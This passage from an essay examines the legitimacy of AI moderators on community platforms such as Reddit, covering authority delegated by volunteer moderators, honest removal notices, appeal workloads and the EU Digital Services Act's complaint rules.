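The volunteers also have only partial control over what the AI moderator enforces, because the model interprets their rules and, as Neumann and colleagues point out, its developer's instructions come first. Part of each decision therefore comes from a company that members never accepted as a moderator. With a tool such as Reddit's Rules Hub, the platform also controls the software. After the 2023 protest, some members may not give Reddit the trust they give the volunteers.

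Some evidence suggests that members who accept their moderators also accept the tools those moderators use. Reddit's moderators have used AutoModerator for years, and only 4% of the people who wrote comments in Jhaver and colleagues' survey brought up problems with automated tools. But a keyword filter is predictable, so its decisions are in effect ones the volunteers made in advance. When an AI moderator judges an unusual post, it makes a decision that no volunteer has made, which is closer to the work of a new colleague than of a tool. Members who like the existing moderators don't automatically accept a new one. They usually wait to see how the new moderator behaves, and they expect the others to step in if it goes badly.

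Suppose an AI moderator on a woodworking subreddit removes a member's free timber calculator as self-promotion while the human moderators are asleep. The member gets a message signed "the moderators", though none of them has seen the post, and nobody looks at it the next day either.

The volunteers did make a decision when they adopted the rule, tested it on old posts and judged its error rate acceptable. Speed cameras are similar in that no officer sees the car, and most people accept the tickets. But a camera measures a fact, and the driver can contest the ticket. Whether a free calculator counts as self-promotion is a matter of judgement, so acceptance depends more on whether someone will review the case when the author objects.

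Authors can appeal a removal only if they know about it. If an AI moderator makes 1,000 removals a month and 3% are mistakes, 30 authors have good grounds for appeal. If 42% of them never notice the removal, as in the survey, 12 or 13 of those cases will never reach a human. If the removal message is signed in a way that falsely implies a person read the post, it overstates the decision's authority, and an author who finds out may trust the volunteers less.

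An AI moderator can therefore get some authority from the volunteers for clear rules and easy cases, as long as they notify authors honestly and are willing to reconsider decisions. On contested posts, it has little authority until a volunteer has read the post and taken responsibility for the decision.

### Appeals

An appeal is a request to reconsider a moderation decision. It lets the post's author be heard after the decision, which is often the only practical time because moderators can't consult everyone before removing spam. An appeal is worth making only if the moderators tell the author about the removal and name the rule, and if whoever hears the appeal can restore the post. It is better for a second person to hear it than the one who made the decision. A model that reviews its own removal with the same instructions will probably repeat its mistake.

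Appeals take time that volunteer moderators may not have. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts in a month, half written by people and half by agents. If people appeal one in ten of their removals and each appeal takes five minutes to review, moderators spend a little over four hours on these appeals. If the agents' software also appeals every removal automatically, the total rises to nearly 46 hours. Moderators could limit each operator to one appeal covering all of their agents' posts, but they would need to know who operates each agent.

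In the European Union, the Digital Services Act makes some appeals a legal right. An online platform has to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20 requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal can still be fully automatic, though the platform has to tell the user if it was. "Supervision" also leaves some room for interpretation, since it arguably includes a staff member approving a model's recommendation within seconds.

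The duty applies to companies and other organisations that run online platforms. It exempts those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless they run a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A hobbyist's forum is therefore normally exempt, but Reddit isn't, and nor is Wikipedia, which is on the list of very large platforms.

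How the Act applies to volunteers is less clear. The right to complain covers the platform provider's decisions, and a volunteer who removes a post under a subreddit's own rule isn't obviously acting for Reddit. If Reddit's software removes the post under a rule that a volunteer wrote and switched on, the decision is arguably either Reddit's or the volunteer's. The author of the timber calculator might have a right to human supervision of the complaint, or might depend entirely on the volunteers' goodwill.

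The Act gives these rights to people and organisations that use a platform, so an agent has no right to complain, but its operator does. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. An operator whose software appeals every removal could therefore be temporarily unable to contest a mistaken one.
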